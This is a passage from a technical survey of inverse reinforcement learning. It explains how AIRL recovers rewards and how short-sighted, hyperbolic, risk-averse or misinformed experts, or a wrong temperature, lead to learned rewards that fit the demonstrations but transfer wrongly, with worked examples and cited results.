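*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds a method for recovering rewards on this fact. It also states that when the expert model is wrong, the model still implies a reward, but that reward need not be the agent's real one. An AIRL run with an unrestricted f can therefore copy a biased expert perfectly, with the discriminator stuck at 1/2, and return a reward the expert never had, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the expert was soft-optimal.

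The other rewards that make the same policy soft-optimal are log π plus some reward shaping. The true reward is in this family exactly when the expert is soft-optimal for it. If it is in the family, the remaining problem is to pick it out. Otherwise, no rule for choosing a member can find it.

The same paper proves that, when the expert is soft-optimal, using log π_E as the reward gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount stay the same. For example, the true return is 1 for always taking A and 0.5 for always taking B and then a random exit. With the soft-optimal traveller's log probabilities as rewards, the returns are −1.76 and −0.19 + 0.9 × (−2.30) = −2.26, so the difference is again 0.5. With the Boltzmann-rational traveller's log probabilities, the difference is 2.57, about five times the true difference.

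Like other shaped rewards, log π_E can fail when the environment changes, even if the expert is soft-optimal. If the city closes the roundabout and B ends the trip at once, a policy trained on log π_E still takes B, because B's reward is −0.19 and the alternative's is −1.76. B's reward still includes the value of the roundabout's ten exits. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics.

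### Separating the reward from the value of what follows

To get a reward that survives a change of dynamics, Fu and colleagues gave f a fixed structure:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is meant to be the reward, and h is a potential that absorbs any shaping. The structure imitates the soft advantage. If the true reward r depends only on the state, and each action has one certain outcome s′, then for a soft-optimal expert

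log π_E(a|s) = r(s) + γV_soft(s′) − V_soft(s)

One solution is g = r and h = V_soft. To look for others, write g = r + δ and h = V_soft + Δ, where δ and Δ are errors. Subtracting the two equations leaves

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0

for every possible step. In a given state s, the first two terms are the same whichever action the expert takes, so Δ must have the same value at every state that s can lead to. If comparisons of this kind connect all the states, Δ is a constant c everywhere, and δ = (1 − γ)c. AIRL then recovers the true reward up to a constant.

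The constant, like GAIL's constant reward, is harmless only if all episodes last equally long. Gleave and Toyer add that AIRL's training data leave out whatever follows the end of an episode, so AIRL can't learn a reward for having finished. They recommend comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length.

Kang's notes show that wrong rewards fit again if any condition of this proof fails. One condition is that g does not depend on the action. If it does, any potential h will fit, because g(s,a) can be set to log π_E(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s) to compensate.

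The true reward must not depend on the action either. At the junction it does, since A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0.5 in the same state. A state-only g can still match the soft-optimal traveller's choices exactly if the potential at the end of a trip is zero. It gives the roundabout a reward of -0.56, which is worth -0.5 at the junction after discounting. When the roundabout is closed, this penalty never applies, and the learned reward is the same for A and B.

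Random transitions cause a different difficulty, because the expert's log π_E(a|s) is one number for each action, while g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) changes with the next state. Gleave and Toyer describe the case where two actions can lead to the same next state with different probabilities. The structured f gives both actions the same score when either one leads there, even if the expert strongly prefers one of them. A 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues, which Kang discusses, replaces h(s′) with its expected value under a learned model of the dynamics. This makes an exact fit possible again, but the reward may still be ambiguous, because an error Δ goes undetected if its expected next value is the same for every action. Ruling that out requires actions whose outcomes differ in enough ways.

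The requirement that comparisons connect all the states is less intuitive. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs joins them. Gleave and Toyer show that an ordinary grid can fail this test. Suppose its cells are coloured like a checkerboard and every action moves to a neighbouring cell. Each move then switches colour, so cells link only to others of the same colour. With a discount of 0.9, we can add 1 to the reward of every white cell and subtract 0.9 from the reward of every black cell without changing the expert's behaviour. AIRL may return this altered reward. If the new environment has a "stay" action, a robot could then collect the extra 1 at every step by standing on a white cell. If the original grid had included a "stay" action, all the cells would have been linked and the problem would not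 arise.

Recovering g at a state also requires a transition into that state. Nothing leads back to the junction, for example, so the traveller's choices determine only the difference g − h there, not g itself.

Finally, training has to reach its exact end point. Before then, f still contains the term log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)), which depends on the states the learner currently visits, and AIRL has no general guarantee of convergence. A biased expert can make the end point unreachable. With 16 states and four actions, an expert's policy has 48 free probabilities, while g and h together have only 32 values. Most policies that are not soft-optimal for a state-only reward therefore have no exact fit, and AIRL can only approximate them. This makes the restricted form more informative than the unrestricted one, because a persistent misfit is a sign that some assumption is wrong, although it doesn't show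 which one.

### The 2017 experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states and four actions, where the reward was 1 for any action in one particular state and 0 everywhere else. AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when it could also depend on the action. They then drew new dynamics and trained new policies on each learned reward. Policies trained on the state-only reward were optimal, while those trained on the action-dependent reward did little better than a random policy.

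Randomly drawn dynamics normally involve chance, so the proof does not cover this success. Kang's analysis may explain it. For an error in the potential to go undetected, its expected next value would have to be the same under all four actions in each of the 16 states. That gives 48 equations for 16 numbers, and in a random problem only a constant is likely to satisfy them.

Two larger tests also changed the environment between learning the reward and using it. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the gap in the wall moved from the left side to the right. In the second, the four-legged Ant robot learned to run, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs in the changed environments.

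| Method | Learned reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy reused unchanged | no reward returned | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | not learned | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The action-dependent reward sent the point along its old path, which the wall now blocked. On the disabled ant, state-only AIRL was the only learning method that produced forward movement. The ant turned its body around and crawled on its two hind legs. The score was only 41% of what the true reward achieved with the same training algorithm, so the learned reward either failed to capture part of the true reward or was harder to optimise. The implementation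 also made the problem easier by using a linear function of the state for g in these tasks and a neural network only for h.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state hurt AIRL's performance even when the environment stayed the same. On four standard imitation tasks with 50 demonstrations each, AIRL with an action-dependent reward performed about as well as GAIL. On HalfCheetah it scored 1,840, against 1,643 for GAIL. With a state-only reward, AIRL scored only 892 on that task, probably because the restricted f could not represent the expert's choices closely enough.

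Later studies often found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) reports that earlier critics blamed the linked-states condition or gaps in the recovery proof. Fu and colleagues stated that all their test environments met the condition, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard robot simulations and Atari games meet it.

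Zhang and his co-authors propose a different test. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy. The test requires the rank of P minus the identity matrix to be one less than the number of states. Large random matrices almost always pass, so they conclude that AIRL's design is sound and that the problem comes from noisy policy training. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only data from the current policy, then using that reward to train a policy in the new environment with an algorithm that reuses old data. They report much better transfer from this combination.

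That may be good practical advice, but the rank test can't guarantee that the reward is right. The test averages over the expert's actions, but whether the reward is ambiguous depends on comparing those actions. The checkerboard grid passes the test whenever the expert can eventually get from any cell to any other, yet the false reward for white cells still fits the expert's behaviour perfectly.

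None of the 2017 experiments tested AIRL with a wrong model of the expert. Fu and colleagues trained every expert by reinforcement learning on the true reward, then hid that reward from AIRL. For the small random problems they used soft value iteration, which computes exactly the soft-optimal policy that the theory assumes. No expert was short-sighted, held a false belief about the environment or varied in skill between demonstrations. The successes show that AIRL can separate a reward from the dynamics when the expert behaves roughly as the model predicts, but they don't show what reward it returns when the expert behaves differently.

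## Working out the reward learned from a biased expert

We can see what AIRL returns for a biased expert by taking a problem with only three rewards, choosing the bias ourselves and solving for the reward that fits. The calculations below assume unlimited demonstrations and training that converges, so none of the errors come from scarce data or unfinished training.

### An expert who looks one step ahead

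From the starting state, one action leads to X, which has a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other leads to Y, which has a reward of 0, and then to Z, which has a reward of 3 and ends the episode. Rewards depend only on the state, the discount is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. The expert chooses only at the start, because X, Y and Z each offer a single action.

From the start, X is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the route through Y to Z is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. A far-sighted soft-optimal expert therefore heads for Z with log-odds of 2.43 − 0.9 = 1.53, or 82% of the time. An expert with the same rewards and temperature who looks only one step ahead compares 0.9 for X with 0 for Y, and so heads for Z with log-odds of −0.9, or 29% of the time.

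AIRL with a state-only reward fits g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) to the logarithms of these probabilities. At X, Y and Z the only action has probability 1, whose logarithm is zero. With a potential of zero at the end of the trip, this makes h(X) = g(X), h(Z) = g(Z) and h(Y) = g(Y) + 0.9g(Z). Matching the log-odds at the start then requires

0.9g(Y) + 0.81g(Z) − 0.9g(X) = −0.9

The true rewards make the left-hand side 1.53, so they are not a solution. If we isolate the error by holding g(X) and g(Y) at their true values of 1 and 0, g(Z) is 0 instead of its true value of 3. The same calculation for the far-sighted expert gives 3. The maximum-causal-entropy model assumes that the expert took Z into account, so with g(X) and g(Y) fixed, it fits the expert's behaviour only if g(Z) is 0.

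This layout determines only that one combination of the three rewards. Even with a far-sighted expert, AIRL could not determine each reward separately, because Z is the only state that Y leads to and so fails the linking condition. But the true reward would then be one of the solutions, whereas with the short-sighted expert it is not.

In this layout, all the solutions make the route to X worth 0.9 more than the route to Z, so a policy that maximises any of them goes to X and loses 1.53 in discounted true reward.

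### The same rewards in a new layout

Suppose we now move Z so that X and Z are both one step from the start. With g(X) = 1 and g(Z) = 0, an optimiser of the learned reward goes to X and gets 0.9, which is 1.8 less than the 2.7 it would have got from Z.

The learned reward also fails to predict the expert's choices in this layout. The short-sighted expert can see both prizes here and would choose Z 86% of the time, but the learned reward predicts 29%. It matched the expert's choices perfectly in the first layout, but accuracy on observed behaviour does not guarantee correct conclusions about preferences, as Steinhardt and Evans point out in a post on misspecification in IRL.

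Other solutions have the error in a different place. The table shows four rewards that fit the first layout exactly, and how often each predicts that the expert will choose Z in the second layout.

| Explanation for avoiding the route to Z | g(X) | g(Y) | g(Z) | Predicted share of Z in second layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z is worthless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| Y is unpleasant | 1 | −2.7 | 3 | 86% |
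| X is better than it really is | 3.7 | 0 | 3 | 35% |
| Smallest sum of squared rewards | 0.36 | −0.36 | −0.32 | 35% |

Only the reward that makes Y unpleasant transfers correctly, but the first set of demonstrations gives no evidence for it over the others. A common penalty on large rewards would select the reward in the last row, and an optimiser using that reward would go to X.

More demonstrations give only limited help. If we fit a single g to both layouts and keep g(X) at 1, we get the rewards in the second row, which reproduce the expert's behaviour in both. An optimiser using these rewards still goes to X in the first layout, because they represent the expert's short sight as a dislike of Y. Adding a third layout, with X and Y each one step away, leaves −2 for X, −3 for Y and 0 for Z as the only solution. These are the true rewards with 3 subtracted from each, and they make the short-sighted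 expert appear to dislike long trips.

A state-only reward can therefore fit a short-sighted expert's behavior exactly across several environments. In this example, a contradiction appears only if we add another prize of a different size and show it to the expert from both one and two steps away. The new prize's learned reward would have to be 0 to match the expert's behavior from two steps away, but different from Z's to match it from one step away.

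### Discounting that changes with delay

An expert who looks one step ahead gives zero weight to everything beyond the next state. People usually discount the future less sharply than that, but their discount rate isn't constant. Exponential discounting, which GAIL and AIRL use, multiplies a reward by the same factor for every step of delay. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens.

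*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates the effect with money. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. An exponential discounter would make the same choice at both times.

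Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, restate an older proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. In their example, a person can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (0). A member can exercise (−16) and enjoy the benefits one step later (30), or go home (0). With k = 1, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying looks worthwhile. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

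What this person does depends on how well they foresee the change. A naïve agent expects to stick to the plan, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent knows that it would not exercise, so it never buys it. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. All three have the same rewards and the same discount function.

We can see what AIRL would infer by adding noise at temperature 1 and fitting a state-only reward with a discount of 0.9. The negative rewards in this example are attached to actions, but each state can be entered in only one way, so we can move each one to the state that follows and divide it by 0.9. The true reward is then −1/0.9 = −1.11 for being a member and 30 − 16/0.9 = 12.2 for having exercised. The table shows the results of the fit.

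| Expert | Buys | Exercises once a member | Learned reward for being a member | Learned reward for having exercised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, discount 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | −1.11 | 12.2 |
| Naïve hyperbolic | 73% | 27% | 0.80 | −1.11 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | 27% | 27% | −1.42 | −1.11 |

The naïve expert appears to enjoy owning a gym membership and dislike the results of exercise, while the sophisticated expert appears to dislike both. The state-only reward fits each expert exactly, so training would not reveal a problem. A policy that optimises the reward learned from the naïve expert buys the membership and goes home without exercising. The expert initially valued that outcome at −1 and the original plan at 1.

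Evans and his co-authors avoid this kind of error by building the bias into their model of how the agent plans. In one of their examples, an agent sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Someone who wanted donuts all along would have gone to a nearer branch. Their method computes the probability of many combinations of rewards, discount rates, noise levels and types of planner, given the agent's path. When an agent chose donuts on two trips out of three, the method put the probability that it preferred the café at 0.59. A version without time-inconsistent discounting inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the other trip as noise.

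Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge the same three trips, and 54% said that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is hardly distinguishable from an even split. The inferred preference could also be checked only against human intuition, because nobody knew the true one. The study shows that a different planner can reverse the inferred preference, but gives only weak evidence that the reversal is correct.

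An analyst who knows the expert's discount function exactly may still not learn enough about the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where episodes must end, many rewards produce the same behaviour under hyperbolic discounting but different best policies under exponential discounting. The only exception in their theorem is when both discount functions reduce a reward's value by the same amount after one step.

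The gym example shows why. Suppose the reward for buying rises by 12.5 and the reward for each of a member's two actions falls by 25. When the naïve agent decides whether to buy, it gives the later loss a weight of 1/2, which cancels the gain. Once it is a member, both actions are worse by the same amount, so its behaviour doesn't change. An agent with a discount of 0.9 gives the loss a weight of 0.9, so buying becomes worse by 10. Its best plan under the original rewards was to buy and exercise, worth 8.9. That plan is now worth −1.1, and the agent should stay at home. A state-only reward rules out this particular change because it cannot reward the purchase separately from being a member.

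State-only rewards cannot account for every kind of hyperbolic behaviour. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between $1 at some time and $1.10 one step later. A resolute agent, which always values outcomes from today's standpoint, may take the $1 if the offer comes today but wait for the $1.10 if it comes 365 steps from now. If the recorded state doesn't include the time, no reward can make a soft-optimal policy do both, and the learner can only match an average of the two. Naïve and sophisticated agents can avoid this problem because they can behave in the same way whenever they reach a given state.

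### Risk aversion

In the maximum-causal-entropy model, an expert judges a gamble by its average reward. Many people would rather have a guaranteed reward of 5 than an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use this example to ask whether a reward function can express such a preference.

Suppose an expert values a total of x at √(5x), a curve that rises less steeply as x grows. A total of 5 is then worth 5, and a total of 11 is worth 7.42. If we ignore the discount, the sure prize of 5 is worth 5 − 7.42/2 = 1.29 more to the expert than an even chance of 11 or nothing. At temperature 1, the expert therefore takes the sure prize 78% of the time, while a risk-neutral expert would take it 38% of the time. If we fix the rewards for 5 and for nothing at their true values, the fit accounts for the expert's dislike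 of risk by giving the prize of 11 a reward of 7.42 instead of 11.

For a single gamble, this is a reasonable description of the expert's preferences, and the state-only reward reproduces it exactly. But suppose someone uses the learned reward to train a policy that faces the same choice 100 times. Each gamble is worth 3.71 under the learned reward, so the policy always takes the sure 5, for a total of 500. The gambles would give about 550, with little chance of a bad total because wins and losses average out. An expert who cares about the total would value the gambles at about 52.4 and the sure prizes at 50, and so would accept the risks that the policy refuses.

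The outcome depends on whether the expert's aversion applies to each reward or to their sum. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) represents some biases, including exaggerated sensitivity to losses, as a transformation f(r) of each reward as it arrives. An expert with such a bias plans as an unbiased expert would with the reward f(r), so if the original reward depends only on the state, a state-only learned reward absorbs the bias completely. This is an error if the user regards r, rather than f(r), as what the expert really wants.

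If the aversion applies to the total, Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward can express it in general when the discount is at least 0.5. If two rewards rank every possible trajectory in the same order, their returns must be linear functions of each other, so neither return can be a curved function of the other. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, such as the single gamble, where each state has only one possible history. But they also point out that a reward built for one such environment no longer produces the same behaviour in another.

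A risk-averse expert's choice can depend on what they have already earned. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) gives the example of a person who arrives with either nothing or €1,000 and chooses between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. With even odds and the same curve as before, the expert gambles 11% of the time when they arrive with nothing and 69% of the time when they arrive with €1,000. If the recorded state leaves out the money and both cases are equally common, the expert appears to gamble 40% of the time, which is wrong for both cases. Adding past earnings to the state would solve this, but the number of states can then grow exponentially with the length of the task.

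Lazzati and Metelli also prove that risk aversion makes no difference to an optimal expert when outcomes involve no chance. It still affects the reward learned from a noisy expert. In a choice between a sure 5 and a sure 11, the true difference is 6, but the expert above feels a difference of only 2.42 and so makes more mistakes. The learned reward then understates the difference between the prizes, although it still ranks them correctly.

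### False beliefs about the environment

Rawat and Rust describe IRL and its counterpart in economics as inferring the preferences of people who act on their beliefs about what their actions will do. GAIL and AIRL gather practice data from the real environment, or a simulation of it, so AIRL infers a reward from the expert's choices as if the expert knew how that environment works.

A far-sighted expert in the first X–Y–Z layout might wrongly believe that the road from Y reaches Z only half the time and otherwise ends the trip with nothing. This expert values the route through Y at 0.81 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.215 and takes it with log-odds of 0.315, or 58% of the time. Fitting the reward with g(X) and g(Y) held at their true values then gives Z a reward of 1.5, half its true value. An expert who thought the road was closed would take the route 29% of the time, exactly as often as the short-sighted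 expert did. From these demonstrations, an observer could not tell whether the expert was short-sighted, held a false belief about the road, or was indifferent to Z.

Exaggerated confidence has the opposite effect. Chan and colleagues model the illusion of control by raising each outcome's probability to a power and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. With a power of 2, a 70% chance of success becomes 84%. If failure gives no reward, the fitted value of the prize is 1.2 times its true value.

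Sometimes the expert hasn't noticed an option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they overlooked a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In a simulation from the paper, the best route avoided both a goal and a patch of lava, but a person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so they demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed they had rejected the best route, and the resulting policy received 0.666 less true reward than one based on a correct list of the person's options.

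A mistaken belief can also make an expert seek out something that isn't there. In another example from Evans and his co-authors, an agent takes a longer route to the vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. It may have been avoiding the donut store, or it may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. If we assume that the agent has accurate knowledge and discounts consistently, only noise or a liking for something along the longer route can explain the detour.

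A state-only reward can account for an expert's false belief if the belief affects every visit to a state in the same way, as in the X–Y–Z example. It can't if the expert is right in one place and wrong in another. Suppose X and Z are each one step from two different junctions. At the first, the expert chooses Z 86% of the time. At the second, the expert mixes up the signs and arrives at X 86% of the time while trying to reach Z. Fitting the first junction requires g(Z) − g(X) to be 2, but fitting the second requires it to be −2. If the two junctions are equally common in the data, the best fit sets g(X) and g(Z) equal. A reward that also depends on the action can fit both junctions by favoring a particular turn at each, even though the expert has no such preference.

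Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tested the effect in a simulated grid world, with a demonstrator who planned well but had a false model of the environment. Maximum-causal-entropy IRL learned the wrong reward when it assumed the demonstrator knew the real dynamics. It learned an accurate reward when they first estimated the demonstrator's beliefs from tasks with known rewards and used those beliefs in the planner.

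They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The players crashed often, and their controls would have suited a slower game with weaker forces. When the program used that slower game to infer where each player was trying to go, and chose thrusters to take the spacecraft there, players landed more often and crashed less. This suggests that their errors were systematic as well as random. But the experiment did not show whether the players misunderstood the physics or understood it and reacted slowly, since a slower game would suit them in either case.

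## How much error in the expert model a reward survives

Short-sighted and misinformed experts are far from the model that AIRL assumes. Real demonstrators may be closer to it, so the effect of smaller errors on the learned reward also matters. The mildest error is assuming the wrong temperature for an expert who is soft-optimal.

### A wrong temperature

A soft-optimal policy depends on the reward and the temperature only through their ratio. AIRL fixes the temperature at 1, so it learns r/α_E, plus any shaping, from an expert with reward r and temperature α_E. For a careful expert with a temperature of 0.1, the learned reward is ten times too large.

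Learning a reward at the wrong scale does no harm if a policy is trained to maximise only that reward, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are better. The scale matters when the reward is combined with something measured in fixed units, such as a hand-written penalty of 5 for causing damage. If the learned reward is ten times too large, that penalty deters damage only as much as a penalty of 0.5 would with a correctly scaled reward.

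An entropy bonus is also in fixed units. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the loss when the new policy keeps the bonus and the learner has assumed temperature α. They measure the loss in reward plus weighted entropy. With unlimited demonstrations it is at most

(α/α_E − 1)² × C

where C measures how sharply the best achievable value curves as the reward changes. In an environment without chance and with one starting state, C is the variance of the soft-optimal policy's total reward, divided by α. For a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0 at α = 1, C is 0.197. If α/α_E is 1.1, the actual loss is 0.001, and if it is 1.2, the loss is 0.0037, nearly four times as much. More demonstrations do not reduce this loss. The bound requires a fairly small mismatch, finitely many states and a reward that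 is a weighted sum of known features.

### A Boltzmann-rational expert

Even a Boltzmann-rational expert, who also makes random mistakes, violates AIRL's model. If the other rewards are held at their true values, this traveller's choices at the junction with the ten-exit roundabout imply a reward of 0.5 − 2.07 = −1.57 for B. The 2.07 is 0.9 × log 10, the value a soft-optimal traveller would place on the choice of exits.

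The same error appears in any environment. For an expert at temperature 1, define

u(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q_opt(s,b)) − max_b Q_opt(s,b)

This is zero when a state offers only one action, and at most log n when it offers n. The reward that makes the Boltzmann-rational expert look soft-optimal is

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) − γ E[u(s′)]

To check this, suppose V_soft(s) is max_b Q_opt(s,b) + u(s). The two u terms cancel in the equation for Q_soft, so Q_soft = Q_opt. The log-sum of Q_opt is then the V_soft we assumed. AIRL therefore makes the expert appear to dislike states with many good options, because a soft-optimal expert would have visited them more often.

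The table varies the true reward for B and keeps everything else the same. A always has a reward of 1.

| True reward for B | Traveller takes B | Learned reward for B | Best action under learned reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | −1.57 | A | 0 |
| 1.5 | 62% | −0.57 | A | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 82% | 0.43 | A | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | 92% | 1.43 | B | 0 |

In the third row, the traveller takes the better action 82% of the time and earns 2.23 on average. A policy that optimises the learned reward never takes that action and earns 1.

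Restricting the reward to depend only on the state would not expose the error. If the true reward is r(s), shaping turns r̂ into r(s) − u(s), which also depends only on the state and fits the expert exactly.

The error shrinks as the expert becomes more careful. At a temperature of 0.1, the learned reward for B in the first row is 0.29 after rescaling, while the true value is 0.5. The optimiser then wrongly avoids B only if B's true reward is between 1 and 1.21. At a temperature of 1, that range is 1 to 3.07.

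### Two standards for a good enough reward

In 2023, Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors in the planner leave the learned reward usable. Let f be the planner that the algorithm assumes and g the one that the expert really has. If the true reward is R, the recordings show the policy g(R), and the algorithm returns some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). They judge R̂ by two standards, both for a fixed environment and discount:

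- **Same best policies:** R̂ and R have exactly the same optimal policies.
- **Same ranking:** for every pair of policies, R̂ gives the first a higher expected return exactly when R does.

The second standard is stricter. They prove that two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ only by shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

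The planner f is robust to misspecification with g, under a given standard, if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent by that standard.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent by that standard.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g are different planners.

The first condition guarantees an acceptable reward when the model of the expert is wrong, and the second guarantees one when the model is right. The table gives the results of both conditions for the three common planners.

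| Assumed planner | Experts tolerated if the best policies must match | Experts tolerated if the ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that give every action some probability and whose most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones | Boltzmann-rational at another temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | Any whose policy is soft-optimal for some reward with the same best policies as the true one | Soft-optimal at another temperature |
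| Strictly optimal | None | None |

The temperature may depend on the reward in any way, but it must be the same in every state. Strict optimality fails the ranking standard even when the expert is optimal, because many rewards share a best policy but rank the other policies differently. The only exception is a problem with one state and two actions.

The proof for the maximum-causal-entropy model starts from the lemma that, if f meets the second condition, f is robust to g exactly when g differs from f and g(R) = f(t(R)) for some map t that sends every reward to an equivalent one. If g has this form, the algorithm finds an R̂ with f(R̂) = f(t(R)), so R̂ is equivalent to t(R) and therefore to R. Conversely, if f is robust to g, we can pick for each R a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). Robustness makes R′ equivalent to R, so the map from R to R′ is the required t.

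Under the ranking standard, t can only combine shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and redistribution does not change it, so neither affects the soft-optimal policy. Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing the temperature by c, so g must be the soft-optimal planner at another temperature.

These results favour the Boltzmann-rational model over the maximum-causal-entropy model that AIRL uses. If only the best policies matter, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any pattern of mistakes in which the best action remains the most likely. The maximum-causal-entropy model does not tolerate even a Boltzmann-rational expert, as the middle rows of the roundabout table show. Neither model tolerates a short-sighted expert who usually heads for the nearer, smaller prize.

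All three planners also fail both standards if the algorithm assumes the wrong discount or the wrong dynamics. For the discount, the only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. For AIRL, "wrong dynamics" means that the expert had a false belief about the environment.

### Small errors in the planner and large errors in the reward

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards, instead of using an exact standard under which a nearly right reward counts as a failure. To compute the distance, the paper first replaces each reward with the smallest one, by sum of squares, that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution. It then scales both results to length 1 and takes half the straight-line distance between them. A distance of 0 means the two rewards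 rank policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in reverse order. Unrelated rewards, which are at right angles to each other, are about 0.71 apart. If someone switches to a policy that scores higher under the learned reward, the true reward lost is at most a constant times this distance times the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies.

A planner f is ε-robust to g if it meets the four conditions with "equivalent" replaced by "at a distance of at most ε". They prove three negative results:

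- **Small changes in behaviour.** Let f be continuous, so that small changes in reward produce small changes in policy. Then for every δ > 0 and every ε < 1, there is a planner g whose policies always stay within δ of f's, but to which f is not ε-robust.
- **A slightly wrong discount.** If shaping does not affect f's policies, then f with one discount is not ε-robust to f with another, for any ε < 0.5, however close the two discounts are. Actions must have some effect on what happens next.
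- **Slightly wrong dynamics.** If redistribution does not affect f's policies, the same holds for f with two different sets of dynamics.

The Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models meet the requirements of all three. Skalse and Abate therefore conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the learned reward. How worrying this is depends on which rewards produce the large errors.

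The first result relies on experts who are almost indifferent. In a single choice at temperature 1, an expert who values A at 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A shift of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. If the expert is nearly indifferent because the options differ little in value, the mistake does little harm. But an expert with a temperature of 100 and a difference of 1 between the options would behave the same way, and the mistake would then do more harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not solve the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

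The second result relies on large rewards that cancel out. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent can go straight to the finish or stop on the way. Suppose the expert's discount is 0.91 and the algorithm assumes 0.90. Now suppose 0.91x is added to the reward for going to the stop and x is subtracted from the reward for leaving it. The expert's behaviour does not change, since 0.91x − 0.91x = 0, so the recordings cannot be used to tell which of the two rewards the expert had. But with a discount of 0.90, the stop gains 0.01x in value. If x is 200, it gains 2, enough to reverse a preference of 1 for going straight to the finish.

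But reversing a preference of 1 this way takes rewards of about 182 and −200. In the X–Y–Z problem, the same error in the discount has little effect. If a far-sighted expert has a discount of 0.91 and AIRL assumes 0.90, AIRL learns a reward of 3.05 for Z instead of the true 3, with the other two rewards held at their true values.

For the third result, Skalse and Abate use a grid whose edges wrap round. The expert believes the grid is slippery, so that trying to move right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right. Both give the opposite values for moves to the left. The expert behaves identically under both, because it expects an average reward of 1 for trying to move right and −1 for trying to move left. If the grid is not slippery,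 only straight moves occur, so the first function favours moving right and the second favours moving left.

Skalse and Abate call their analysis a worst case, since a single bad pair of rewards is enough to make a planner fail. They note that restricting the possible rewards may remove such pairs, as long as the true reward is still allowed. AIRL's state-only reward rules out the pair in the grid example, because it can't reward a direction of movement.

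### Experiments with simulated biases

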